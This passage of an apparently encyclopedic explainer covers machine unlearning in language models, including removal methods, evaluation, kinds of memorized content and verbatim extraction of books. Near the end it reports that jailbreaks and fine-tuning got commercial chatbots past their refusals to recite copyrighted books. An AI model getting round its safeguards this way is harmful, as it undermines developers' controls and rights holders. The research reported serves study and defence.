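# Removing verbatim text, facts, concepts and style from AI models

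## What removing content from a trained model means

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain content. The content may be one person's phone number, a novel, a false statement, or a body of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The field grew out of privacy law and simple classifiers, and it now extends to image generators and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A related field, model editing, changes a model's weights to replace one fact or association with another. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an editor starts with a replacement in mind, while someone who unlearns may only want the old content gone.

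### How a model comes to hold a text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prefix "Her father was a", the model turns it into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the prefix, and from that list computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, developers feed the model real text and score each prediction. The score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

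loss = −log p(next token | prefix)

The loss is about 0.22 when the model assigns the right token a probability of 0.8, and about 4.6 when it assigns a probability of 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A large model has billions of weights, and training repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

During training, each passage slightly changes a great many weights, and later passages change the same weights again. A model can still recite some passages word for word, so their text is in the weights in some sense, but it isn't stored in a separate place. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with a database, where an operator can find an entry and delete it. With a model, the only clean way to delete something is to remove it from the data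 before training.

### From one person's data to "knowledge"

Researchers first tried to remove content from trained models for legal reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to be forgotten", lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, points out that companies could do this when they kept data in structured form; Google, for example, could remove links from its index. Many machine-learning researchers think Article 17 also covers trained models, though this is still disputed. Destroying a whole model because one person among thousands had asked would be extreme, so researchers looked for a way to remove that person's examples without retraining on everyone else's.

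Researchers found decent ways to handle deletion requests for small models. One scheme, SISA, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only one small model. SISA doesn't help with a single model that has already been trained on all the data.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, were by their own account the first to unlearn specific token sequences in a language model. Their targets were exact passages of 200 tokens from the training data. Later requests were much less precise, such as making a model forget Harry Potter, an artist's style, or dangerous biology. Liu gives the example of the statement that Joe Biden is the US president, which appears in countless news articles, books and casual messages. Nobody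 can list every occurrence, nor has anyone settled whether forgetting Biden includes forgetting the colour of his cat. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, make the general point that a fact or a capability may derive from training records that no one can identify.

### Removal, suppression and the standard of comparison

As requests became broader, the word "unlearning" came to cover two aims that Bogen and colleagues insist on keeping separate. Removal ends the influence of chosen training data or content on the model's weights. Suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in the outputs, whether or not the weights still hold it.

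Removing content from a model's weights and keeping it out of the model's output are separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. A filter that blocks a phone number before it reaches the user leaves the weights unchanged. If a developer instead deletes every record of that number and trains a new model, the new model may still produce it, because it has seen plenty of other phone numbers. Similarly, a model that never saw a patient's file can guess the patient's illness from similar people's files and a few details in the prompt.

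Researchers use a forget set of examples to represent the content to be removed, and a retain set to specify what must stay unchanged. In the textbook case, the two together make up the whole training set. Researchers then compare the result with a retrained baseline, a new model trained from scratch without the forget set. Training involves chance, so retraining many times would produce a distribution of different models. Xu and colleagues define the strictest version of the goal, exact unlearning, as producing that same distribution. Matching the baseline's answers on a list of test prompts is a much weaker achievement.

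Almost nobody can afford to train the baseline for a large model. To avoid this expense, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write 200 fictitious author biographies, each as 20 questions and answers, and trained existing models a little further on them (fine-tuning). Earlier training data could not contain these invented authors, so the baseline requires only another round of fine-tuning with some of them left out. Outside such benchmarks, even the retain set is often unavailable because of storage, privacy or access limits. Practitioners must generally use an approximate one, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does.

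The baseline also has a problem that money would not fix, because its quality depends on the forget set. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who wants an image generator to forget Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form would probably remove him, but it would ruin the model. These failures are usually called under-forgetting, where the target content still appears when someone asks for it in another way, and over-forgetting, where content that should have stayed is lost or damaged. *Confess What You Know* (2026) traced both to forget sets that do not match what the model has memorized. Incomplete sets left memorized data behind. When a set included material the model had never seen, that material caused most of the damage to the retain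 set and contributed little to the forgetting.

### Four standard methods

Most methods fine-tune the trained model on a new objective. The objective usually has a term that pushes the model away from the forget set, and often another to preserve its behavior on the retain set. Below, F is the forget set, R is the retain set, and L(F) and L(R) are the average prediction loss on each.

**Gradient ascent.** Training pushed the loss on these examples down, so push it back up:

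minimize −L(F)

The intuition is that running the optimization backwards should approximately undo it. A small made-up case shows what happens. Take the prefix "Her father was a" and pretend that the vocabulary has only three words. The model gives "florist", the memorized answer, a probability of 0.80, "baker" 0.15 and "teacher" 0.05. Behind each probability is a raw score; the model exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. One step of gradient ascent with step size 1, applied directly to the scores, lowers the score of "florist" by 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 and raises each other score by that word's own probability. Five steps go like this:

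| Step | florist | baker | teacher | Next cut to the score of "florist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

The memorized word, "florist", is removed as intended, but most of its probability moves to the runner-up, "baker", which ends up about as probable as "florist" was. A retrained baseline would more likely spread that probability over many occupations. Each step also lowers the score of "florist" by more as its probability falls. Once that probability is near zero, each step still lowers the score by almost 1, indefinitely.

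A real model uses the same weights for every other sentence, so this endless pushing is destructive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their TOFU runs, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its outputs turned to gibberish. Its resemblance to the retrained baseline improved briefly and then fell too, as one would expect, since a model never trained on an author doesn't produce gibberish when asked about him. Jang and colleagues had reported little or no harm from gradient ascent in their larger models. I think the two findings are compatible given the size of the request, since Jang and colleagues also saw substantial damage when they tried to remove many passages at once, and less when they worked through them in chunks.

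**Gradient difference.** Add ordinary training on the retain set, so that the model gets worse on one set while practising the other:

minimize −L(F) + L(R)

Maini and colleagues found this better than gradient ascent alone, but still weak. When they used it to make a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters forget 5% of the fictitious authors, scores on the remaining fictitious authors also fell sharply. Scores on real authors fell less, and scores on general world facts hardly changed. Scores fell more on content that was more similar to the target, which suggests that the model handles similar content with shared mechanisms.

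**Negative preference optimization (NPO).** Push down the forget-set answers, but ease off on any answer that has already become unlikely. Write r for the probability of a forget-set answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. Then:

minimize the average over F of (2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ)

β is a positive constant that the experimenter picks. Zhang and colleagues derived the formula from preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers; NPO keeps only the worse answer. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a factor, 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). With β = 1, that factor starts at 1. It falls to about 0.26 when the probability of "florist" has dropped from 0.80 to 0.12, and to about 0.02 at a probability of 0.008, so the updates nearly stop. As β approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang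 and colleagues proved, for a simple logistic model, that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

When models were trained to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO with a retain term was the only tested method that came statistically close to the retrained baseline while keeping most of the model's general ability. The resulting model typically answered questions about those authors with a fluent sentence that followed the old template but had the wrong facts.

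**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).** Leave the output probabilities alone and scramble the internal signal that produces them. Let h(x) be the activations (the internal numbers) at one chosen layer of the model when it reads x, and h₀(x) the same activations in the original model. Let u be a random direction of length 1, fixed in advance, and let c and α be constants:

minimize the average over F of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · the average over R of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

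The left-hand term pushes the activations for every forget-set text towards the same meaningless point, and the right-hand term keeps the activations for other texts where they were. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove hazardous knowledge from models. An early version, CUT, used a meaningful direction, calculated by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" some topic from those for "You are a novice at" it. RMU replaced that direction with the random vector. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) concludes that the constant c should exceed the usual size of the activations on forget-set text.

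*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) illustrates the side effect with a fictional author from the TOFU benchmark whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers get the same signal for both parents, so the model has to answer questions about their jobs the same way.

None of the four methods guarantees anything about what remains in the weights. Each one only lowers a probability or displaces an activation, and Bogen and colleagues would classify all such fine-tuning as suppression. It might also remove something, but only testing can show whether it does.

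### Three ways of checking

The obvious test is to ask the model questions about the forget set, or to give it the opening of a passage and see whether it continues. Testers also ask about other material to see what else the model has lost. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%. TOFU also uses the truth ratio, which compares the probability the model gives to several false answers with the probability it gives to a reworded true one. Testers then check whether the unlearned model's ratios resemble the retrained baseline's. This catches a model that gives a wrong answer but still rates the true one as highly as before. To check for unintended damage, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) separates closely related content that should stay from generic content, because a test on generic content alone can miss damage to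 material closely related to the target. All these tests cover only the questions somebody thought of, and a model that declines to answer may still know the answer.

Testers with access to the weights can look for the content inside the model. They may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. They may use the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words as if they were the final layer's. Or they may use activation patching, which copies activations from one run or model into another to see whether the answer changes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reviews several such studies that found forget-set content inside models that seemed to have lost it. In one, fine-tuning had changed how strongly the final layers drew on certain stored vectors, but not the vectors themselves.

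Failing to find content in a model is weaker evidence than finding it, because a stronger probe might detect what a weaker one missed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose last layer, number 31, appeared free of the sensitive content while layer 28 still revealed it. In the same paper, RMU did well under simple linear probes, but a more powerful decoder, trained to generate text from the same middle layers, reconstructed what those probes had missed. It would help to run such a decoder on a retrained baseline too, since a strong enough decoder might learn some of the answers from its own training.

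The remaining check is to train the unlearned model a little further and see whether the content comes back, which researchers call relearning. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) uses relearning to judge the other checks. Its auditors inspect released models from eight unlearning methods, predict which will recover the content, and score the predictions against relearning tests whose rules they fixed beforehand. Recovery alone proves little, because any model can learn a fact from text that states it. The informative test, which *Position* (2026) recommends, compares the unlearned model with a retrained baseline given the same extra training. If the unlearned model regains the content and the baseline does not, the forget set's influence was still latent in the unlearned model's weights.

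## Four kinds of learned content and how to tell them apart

Before testing whether a model has lost some content, testers have to decide what would count as the content coming back. For example, suppose a model is trained on a book by an invented memoirist, Mara Venn, that contains the sentence "My father sold flowers, badly, on the corner of Dock Street." The model might later recite that sentence, tell a user that Venn's father was a florist, write a page about Venn's life, or describe some other family in the same dry manner. A developer who has stopped the model from reciting the sentence can't assume that it will no longer do the other three.

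These outcomes differ in what stays fixed between the training text and the output:

| Level | Stays fixed | May vary | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | The words | Only the prompt | "My father sold flowers, badly, on the corner of Dock Street." |
| Fact | The claim | The words | "Mara Venn was a florist's daughter." |
| Concept | The subject | The claims about it | An account of Venn's childhood, books and marriages |
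| Style | The manner | The content | "My aunt kept bees, resentfully, behind the chapel." |

The definitions of verbatim, factual and stylistic memorization follow Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*. They count text as verbatim memorized only if the model reproduces a run of training tokens exactly, which they test by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original. In factual memorization, the output matches the meaning of the training text in completely different wording, so they test for it by asking questions about facts that the model has seen only in documents. In stylistic memorization, the output matches the formatting or favourite words of the training text but not its meaning. One output can show several of these. Models very often learn a fact or a style without being able to recite any document that contains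 it.

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition of a concept. It defines a concept as an entity, such as a person or an event, plus every fact that has the entity as its subject or object. To forget the concept, a model has to forget both kinds of fact. A model that has forgotten Harry Potter should not name him when a user asks who defeated Voldemort, and should not answer "Hogwarts" when a user asks where Harry studied. It may still repeat whatever the user's prompt states.

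### Other ways to divide what a model learns

Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, give a longer list of what language models can memorize: verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, writing styles, properties of the training distribution, and alignment goals. Their examples of ideas include reinforcing concrete with steel and the plot in which an orphaned boy learns wizardry at a secret school. They admit that ideas are sometimes hard to tell from facts. The steps of photosynthesis, for example, are both an idea and a fact of biology. Most of what they call ideas belongs with concepts in the table above.

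Style, in their definition, is everything about a text beyond its meaning, including sentence structure, metaphor and level of formality. They also offer a mathematical version, in which a model's output is a weighted mixture of the styles of the authors it has read:

p(y) = Σ w(a) · p(y | a), summed over the authors a

Here p(y) is the probability that the model writes the text y, p(y | a) is the probability of that text in author a's style, and w(a) is the weight of that style in the model's output. The model has memorized Venn's style if one component of the mixture corresponds to it. The formula doesn't provide a way to find that component, so a tester would more likely ask the model for a new passage in Venn's style and check whether an authorship test attributes it to her.

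Properties of the training distribution are facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of documents written by women or the rule developers used to filter out code files. Alignment goals are aims such as harmlessness, which developers instil late in training using human raters. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that models may also pick up some of the raters' political and ethical opinions. Both fall outside the four levels because neither is the wording, claim, subject or style of a particular text.

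Bogen and colleagues classify the same content by where it came from. Observed information is in the training data, such as the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", or just the number inside it. Latent information appears nowhere in the data, but a user can extract it because of patterns the model has learned. For example, if one training text mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. This inference may be wrong, as Carlos could attend by video. Bogen and colleagues also include higher-order concepts, which combine observed and latent information, such as Marie Curie, justice, Cubism and mathematical reasoning. They concede that the line between complex latent information and a concept is somewhat arbitrary.

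The division between observed and latent information cuts across the four levels. Susan's home city is an observed fact and Carlos's whereabouts are a latent one, though a model would state both in the same way. Even exact wording can be latent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note recent findings that models can complete passages they never trained on, because fragments of those passages overlap with other texts. Researchers also classify style differently. Bogen and colleagues count artistic style as a higher-order concept, while Hartmann and colleagues separate writing style from ideas.

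Deleting training examples removes only observed content, so it helps to know whether a given fact was observed or inferred. Hartmann and colleagues suggest removing every statement of the fact from the training data, retraining the model, and asking it about the fact again. If it still answers correctly, it must have reached the answer by reasoning. Because this requires retraining, it works better as a definition than as a test for large models.

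A further distinction concerns how much a request covers. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, separate domain-level forgetting, which covers a whole subject such as the Harry Potter universe, from instance-level forgetting, which covers specific statements such as "Ron is 16 years old." For a domain, the real forget set consists of all the training texts that belong to the subject. For an instance, it consists of the training texts identical to the statement. In both cases they define a larger, ideal forget set. If D is the training data, and x′ ~ x means that two texts carry the same information, then:

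ideal set = real set ∪ {x′ not in D : x′ ~ x for some x in the real set}

An instance-level request therefore covers only verbatim text at first, but covers a fact once paraphrases are included. That suits someone who wants the information removed, but it removes too much for a publisher who objects only to copying and doesn't mind if the model knows Ron's age. The ideal set also includes logical entailments, which have no obvious end, since "Ron is 16" implies that Ron is a teenager and that he is younger than anyone aged 17.

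Unlearning paraphrases along with the original text does seem to help in practice. The TOFU biographies follow fixed templates, so a model can learn to suppress the template and keep the information. Xu and colleagues had the target model reword each statement, then unlearned the originals and the paraphrases together. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, TOFU's score for resemblance to the retrained baseline rose for all five methods they tried. Most gains were small, such as 0.27 to 0.33 for negative preference optimization, but OBLIVIATE's score rose from 0.08 to 0.92.

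Researchers have not settled on names for these scopes. Qiu and colleagues contrast sample-level requests, which list text sequences, with entity-level requests, which cover everything about a person, a book or a bias. *FAME* (2025) uses "instance-level" for removing selected facts about a person, such as contact details, while keeping the rest. An instance here is a fact, however it is worded. In their survey of language-model unlearning, Xu and colleagues sort requests into four sizes: instance, entity, concept and domain.

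TOFU is classified in two ways. *From Domains to Instances* uses it as the instance-level test, while *FAME* and *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) both class it as entity-level. Either label is defensible, since the forget set covers everything about an author but does so as a list of 20 questions and answers. A method may remove those answers without removing the model's underlying knowledge of the author. *From Anchors to Supervision* cites earlier work in which many methods, when given a whole entity to forget, still behaved as if they were forgetting instances. This may be because researchers usually turn an entity-level request into a set of samples before they start.

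### Hard cases

Phone numbers are hard to classify as verbatim text or facts because a sentence giving Susan's number can be reworded, but the number itself stays the same, apart from some hyphens. Hartmann and colleagues call such data structured. A family relationship is unstructured because a text can express it from either side, as in "Ann is Ben's mother" or "Ben is Ann's son."

The fact is the link between the digits and Susan, not the digits alone. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test for such links that checks whether the number becomes more probable when the prompt contains other information about her. A model has learned the fact if it produces the number in reply to a newly worded question, but has memorized a string if it produces the number only after the exact words that preceded it in training. A developer could break the link and leave the model able to print the same digits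 in a list of random numbers. That would probably satisfy Susan, because the number does little harm without her name attached.

Poems cause difficulty at the factual level. Paraphrasing "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as, roughly, "you are nicer than the summer" keeps the claim but loses almost everything a reader wants from the line. Most of the facts worth testing are about the poem, such as its author and number of lines. A poem's style is also only partly its own. A model that had lost every line of Shakespeare could presumably still write a sonnet, because many other poets wrote them.

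A model that writes `for i in range(len(items)):` has reproduced its training data word for word, because countless Python programs contain that line. So has a model that writes "the cat's out of the bag", which Kirchenbauer and colleagues give as an example of verbatim memorization. But the code match is no evidence that the model memorized any particular program, and a baseline retrained without one programmer's files would write the same line. To be useful for removal, the definition of verbatim memorization needs some threshold of length or rarity. Code does make it easy to separate content from style. Two programs can do exactly the same thing and differ only in their variable names and indentation, so a tester can vary the style while holding the content fixed, or the reverse.

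Spiderman fits the definition of a concept as a collection of facts well enough if the model only writes text. For an image generator, that definition leaves out too much, because the facts may include that the suit is red and blue but not how it looks. The model can also learn that look from unofficial pictures, such as photographs of Halloween costumes. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, of the kind visitors take at Disney World, and the model could still draw something resembling the character. This matters legally because copyright can protect a character as well as a particular picture.

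A laboratory procedure involves at least three of the levels. The written protocol is verbatim text, and the temperature at one step is a fact. The whole procedure is closest to a concept, but it doesn't fit the definition by Yamashita and colleagues, who explicitly leave procedural knowledge for later work. A set of facts about a procedure can leave out the order of the steps or what to do when one fails.

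Hartmann and colleagues include a category for algorithms, which a model can hold either as a description of steps or as a behavior it carries out. A model may be able to list the steps of long division without getting the answers right, or the other way round. To test for a description, they suggest giving the model all the steps but one and asking for the missing step. They warn that a correct answer may come from general ability. This is a serious limitation for laboratory procedures, because a model that knows enough ordinary chemistry could supply the missing step without having seen the protocol.

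### An experiment with invented events

The hard cases don't settle whether the levels are separate inside a real model. This is difficult to test with real text because nobody can count how often a fact occurs in the training data, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues used invented facts instead.

The researchers had GPT-4o write 100 short premises about realistic but fictional events, including one about AI-driven ice cream carts. GPT-4o expanded each premise into a fact sheet, a structured list of people, places, dates and causes. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It also wrote five questions about each of the 1,500 documents. The researchers discarded duplicates and any question that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the document, which left 3,036 of the 7,500 questions.

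They then continued training openly available Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. With 50% or 100% fiction, the models seemed to start memorizing the documents word for word immediately. At 5%, the models went through an early period when they also got better at predicting related documents they had never seen. Most of the experiments stay within that period, before the strongest models could recite all the document endings.

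The models never trained on the questions. In the main test, each question came with four possible answers, and the researchers checked whether the model gave the right one the highest probability. They compared several ways of splitting the material:

| Training material | Held back | Gain on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in five styles, all events | One document per style for each event | Among the largest |
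| Documents in four styles, all events | All the news articles, or all the blog posts | Among the largest |
| Documents in five styles, two-thirds of the events | Everything about the other third | Smaller |
| Fact sheets, two-thirds of the events | The other fact sheets | Smallest |

Training on the fact sheets helped the models least with the questions, even though they fit the sheets almost perfectly, with a training loss near zero. This is surprising because the sheets look to a human reader like the easiest material to learn from. Hartmann and colleagues hold that memorizing a text that describes a fact implies memorizing the fact, "though in a low-level representation". In these runs, that representation was of little use for answering questions.

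However, the layout of the sheets may not be the reason. There were only 100 sheets, so the models saw each one many more times than any one document, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not control for that. GPT-4o also wrote the questions from particular documents, so some of the answers may not appear in the sheets. The comparison does support the view that repeating a few texts many times favours recitation, while training on many varied texts favours usable facts. Other research on repetition and on variety in wording also supports this.

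Facts and style were much harder to separate. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters trained on documents about two-thirds of the events, its accuracy on questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. On questions about the other events, which it hadn't read about, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 43.4%. With about 2,000 questions in one group and 1,000 in the other, chance could easily explain the 0.5-point difference between these gains. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement, so the model must have learned something from the fiction that also helped with fiction it hadn't read.

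The questions are part of the explanation. A smaller model had chosen the wrong options for each question from the answers to other questions, and some were implausible. For "Who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon?" the options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". A person could answer correctly without having read anything about it. "Western and Eastern" was an option for nearly a third of all the questions, and the untrained model often preferred it. Learning that such an answer is implausible raises the model's score without teaching it any facts about the events.

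Bad answer options explain only part of the improvement. Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the cases in which the model had merely stopped choosing "Western and Eastern". Of the remaining questions it had first got wrong, the model learned to answer 21.0% of those about events in its training data and 19.1% of those about other events. The documents behind the newly correct answers in the two groups did not share unusually many words or names. The researchers conclude that the models learned mostly "distributionally, not atomically", meaning that they absorbed general patterns in GPT-4o's fiction more than separate facts. They say the slightly higher scores on the trained events might reflect some learning of individual facts, but they could not confirm it.

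Verbatim text therefore looks like a distinct level, since a model can fit a text almost perfectly and gain little that it can use elsewhere. Whether facts and style are similarly distinct remains open, because this test could not have told them apart. Multiple-choice unlearning tests have the same weakness. If a model's score falls after unlearning, it may have lost the facts, or only its ability to recognize a plausible-looking answer. Comparable questions about material the model was not trained on would help show which it lost, because losing the facts should not change the score on those questions.

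## Verbatim text

Verbatim text is the easiest of the four levels to test, because a program can compare a model's output with the original word for word. But the result can depend heavily on which prompt testers choose, how they generate the output and how long a match must be to count.

### Defining extraction

The usual test takes 100 tokens of known training text and splits them into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each. The tester gives the model the prefix and checks whether it continues with the exact suffix. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, describe two versions of the test. In the traditional one, discoverable extraction, the model always picks the most probable next token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Each prompt then has only one continuation, so the answer is yes or no.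 In ordinary use, however, models often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures how often the model would produce the suffix:

p(suffix | prefix) = p(token 1 | prefix) × p(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × p(token 50 | everything before it)

Testers don't need to generate anything to find this number. They run the true text through the model once, read off the probability of each token and multiply. Over 50 tokens, small differences in the per-token probability become very large:

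| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ % | about 10¹⁵ |

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. Text the model has never seen falls far below this threshold. In a novel published after the models' training, only suffixes from the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached 10⁻¹³ %.

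The two versions can give different results. Suppose a model gives 49 tokens of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.999 each, but gives the remaining token 0.4 and another token 0.6 in its place. Greedy decoding picks the other token and fails to reproduce the suffix, although the model would produce it in about 38% of random samples. A removal method that only pushes one token into second place can therefore look completely successful under greedy decoding.

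The minimum length matters because short matches happen by chance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's standard as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, replace the fixed length with a comparison. The tester collects N control texts that resemble the suspected training text but that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. The same procedure then scores every text by how readily the model generates it:

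p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the suspected text) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high, the p-value is 0.001. In such a comparison, OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reproduced 7.54% of 10-token suffixes from its Wikipedia training data. It reproduced unseen suffixes about 24% as often, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. The comparison also detects prompts that give away the answer. A chatbot asked to repeat text in its prompt does so equally well whether or not it was trained on that text, so its success is not evidence of memorization.

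For books and the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, the same approach produced thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would therefore count as memorized even though nobody could ever sample it, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reserve "extractable" for text that passes the comparison and that the model is almost certain to produce within a realistic number of queries. A removal method that lowers a passage's probability from 60% to 10⁻¹⁵ prevents extraction in practice, but the passage may still be a million times more probable than unseen text would be.

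### Recovering whole books

Averages make recitation look rare. Llama 3.1 70B could recite only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. Copyright disputes concern particular books, however, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 of them on 14 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters and calculated how much of the book lay inside at least one extractable suffix. The table gives that share for three minimum probabilities:

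| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

All three models were trained on both books. *Sandman Slim*, by a novelist who sued Meta over its use of his work, is closer to the typical case, since most models memorized little of most books. The books that were heavily memorized were often famous. Results also depend on the length of the prefix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the recoverable share in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

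A model that can recite each part of a book from the part before it may still be unable to recite the whole book in one go. Llama 3.1 70B, however, generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book from the first few words of chapter one, with some help at chapter breaks. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Companies that sell access to chatbots train them to refuse such requests and often filter their outputs. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they report:

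| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 recited the text only after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, while Gemini and Grok recited it without one. Each row comes from a single run, and the settings differed, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Most of the other runs recovered at most 10% of a book, although Claude also recited nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The runs recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained.

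GPT-4.1's low figure is weak evidence about how much text its weights store, because the model began refusing at the end of the first chapter. Fine-tuning can undo such refusals. Cooper describes earlier experiments in which a little extra training made ChatGPT recite pieces of *New York Times* articles. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three leading models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after fine-tuning. Cooper disputes that figure because it includes matches as short as five words, pooled from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains, and because the prompts were detailed summaries that could give the models phrases from the book. But Cooper accepts the longest matches, some of which run to hundreds of words, as genuine recitation.

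### Suppressing known passages

Gradient ascent can be used to train a model to stop reciting a given list of passages. A newer method, BalancedSubnet, learns an on/off mask for individual weights in the MLP layers, the parts of the model that process each token's representation separately. The mask is trained to raise the loss on memorized passages while keeping it low on ordinary text.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested BalancedSubnet on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They collected 1,000 passages that the model could recite and trained the mask on half of them. On the other half, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 6.0%. On famous historical quotations, which were not in the training half, it fell only to 60.0%. The edited model mostly produced nonsense in place of memorized text, and sometimes in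 place of ordinary text. Its perplexity on ordinary text (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) rose from 19.04 to 23.59.

A suppressed passage can also come back when the prompt changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues repeated a stress test by Huang, Yang and Potts, who had shifted the position of the prompts given to unlearned models. In those earlier experiments, the average exact match after gradient ascent grew from 19 tokens to 35. The increase was smaller with BalancedSubnet, from 4.6 tokens to 9.8, but the recited text still more than doubled in length.

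Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, change far fewer weights. Each neuron in an MLP layer has an activation a, which depends on the input, and an output vector v, which is a fixed list of weights. The layer adds up their products:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each product raises the scores of some words in the vocabulary and lowers the scores of others. Take a model that continues "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a" with the rest of Jane Austen's sentence. The method has four steps:

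1. Choose a token in the continuation, such as "single".
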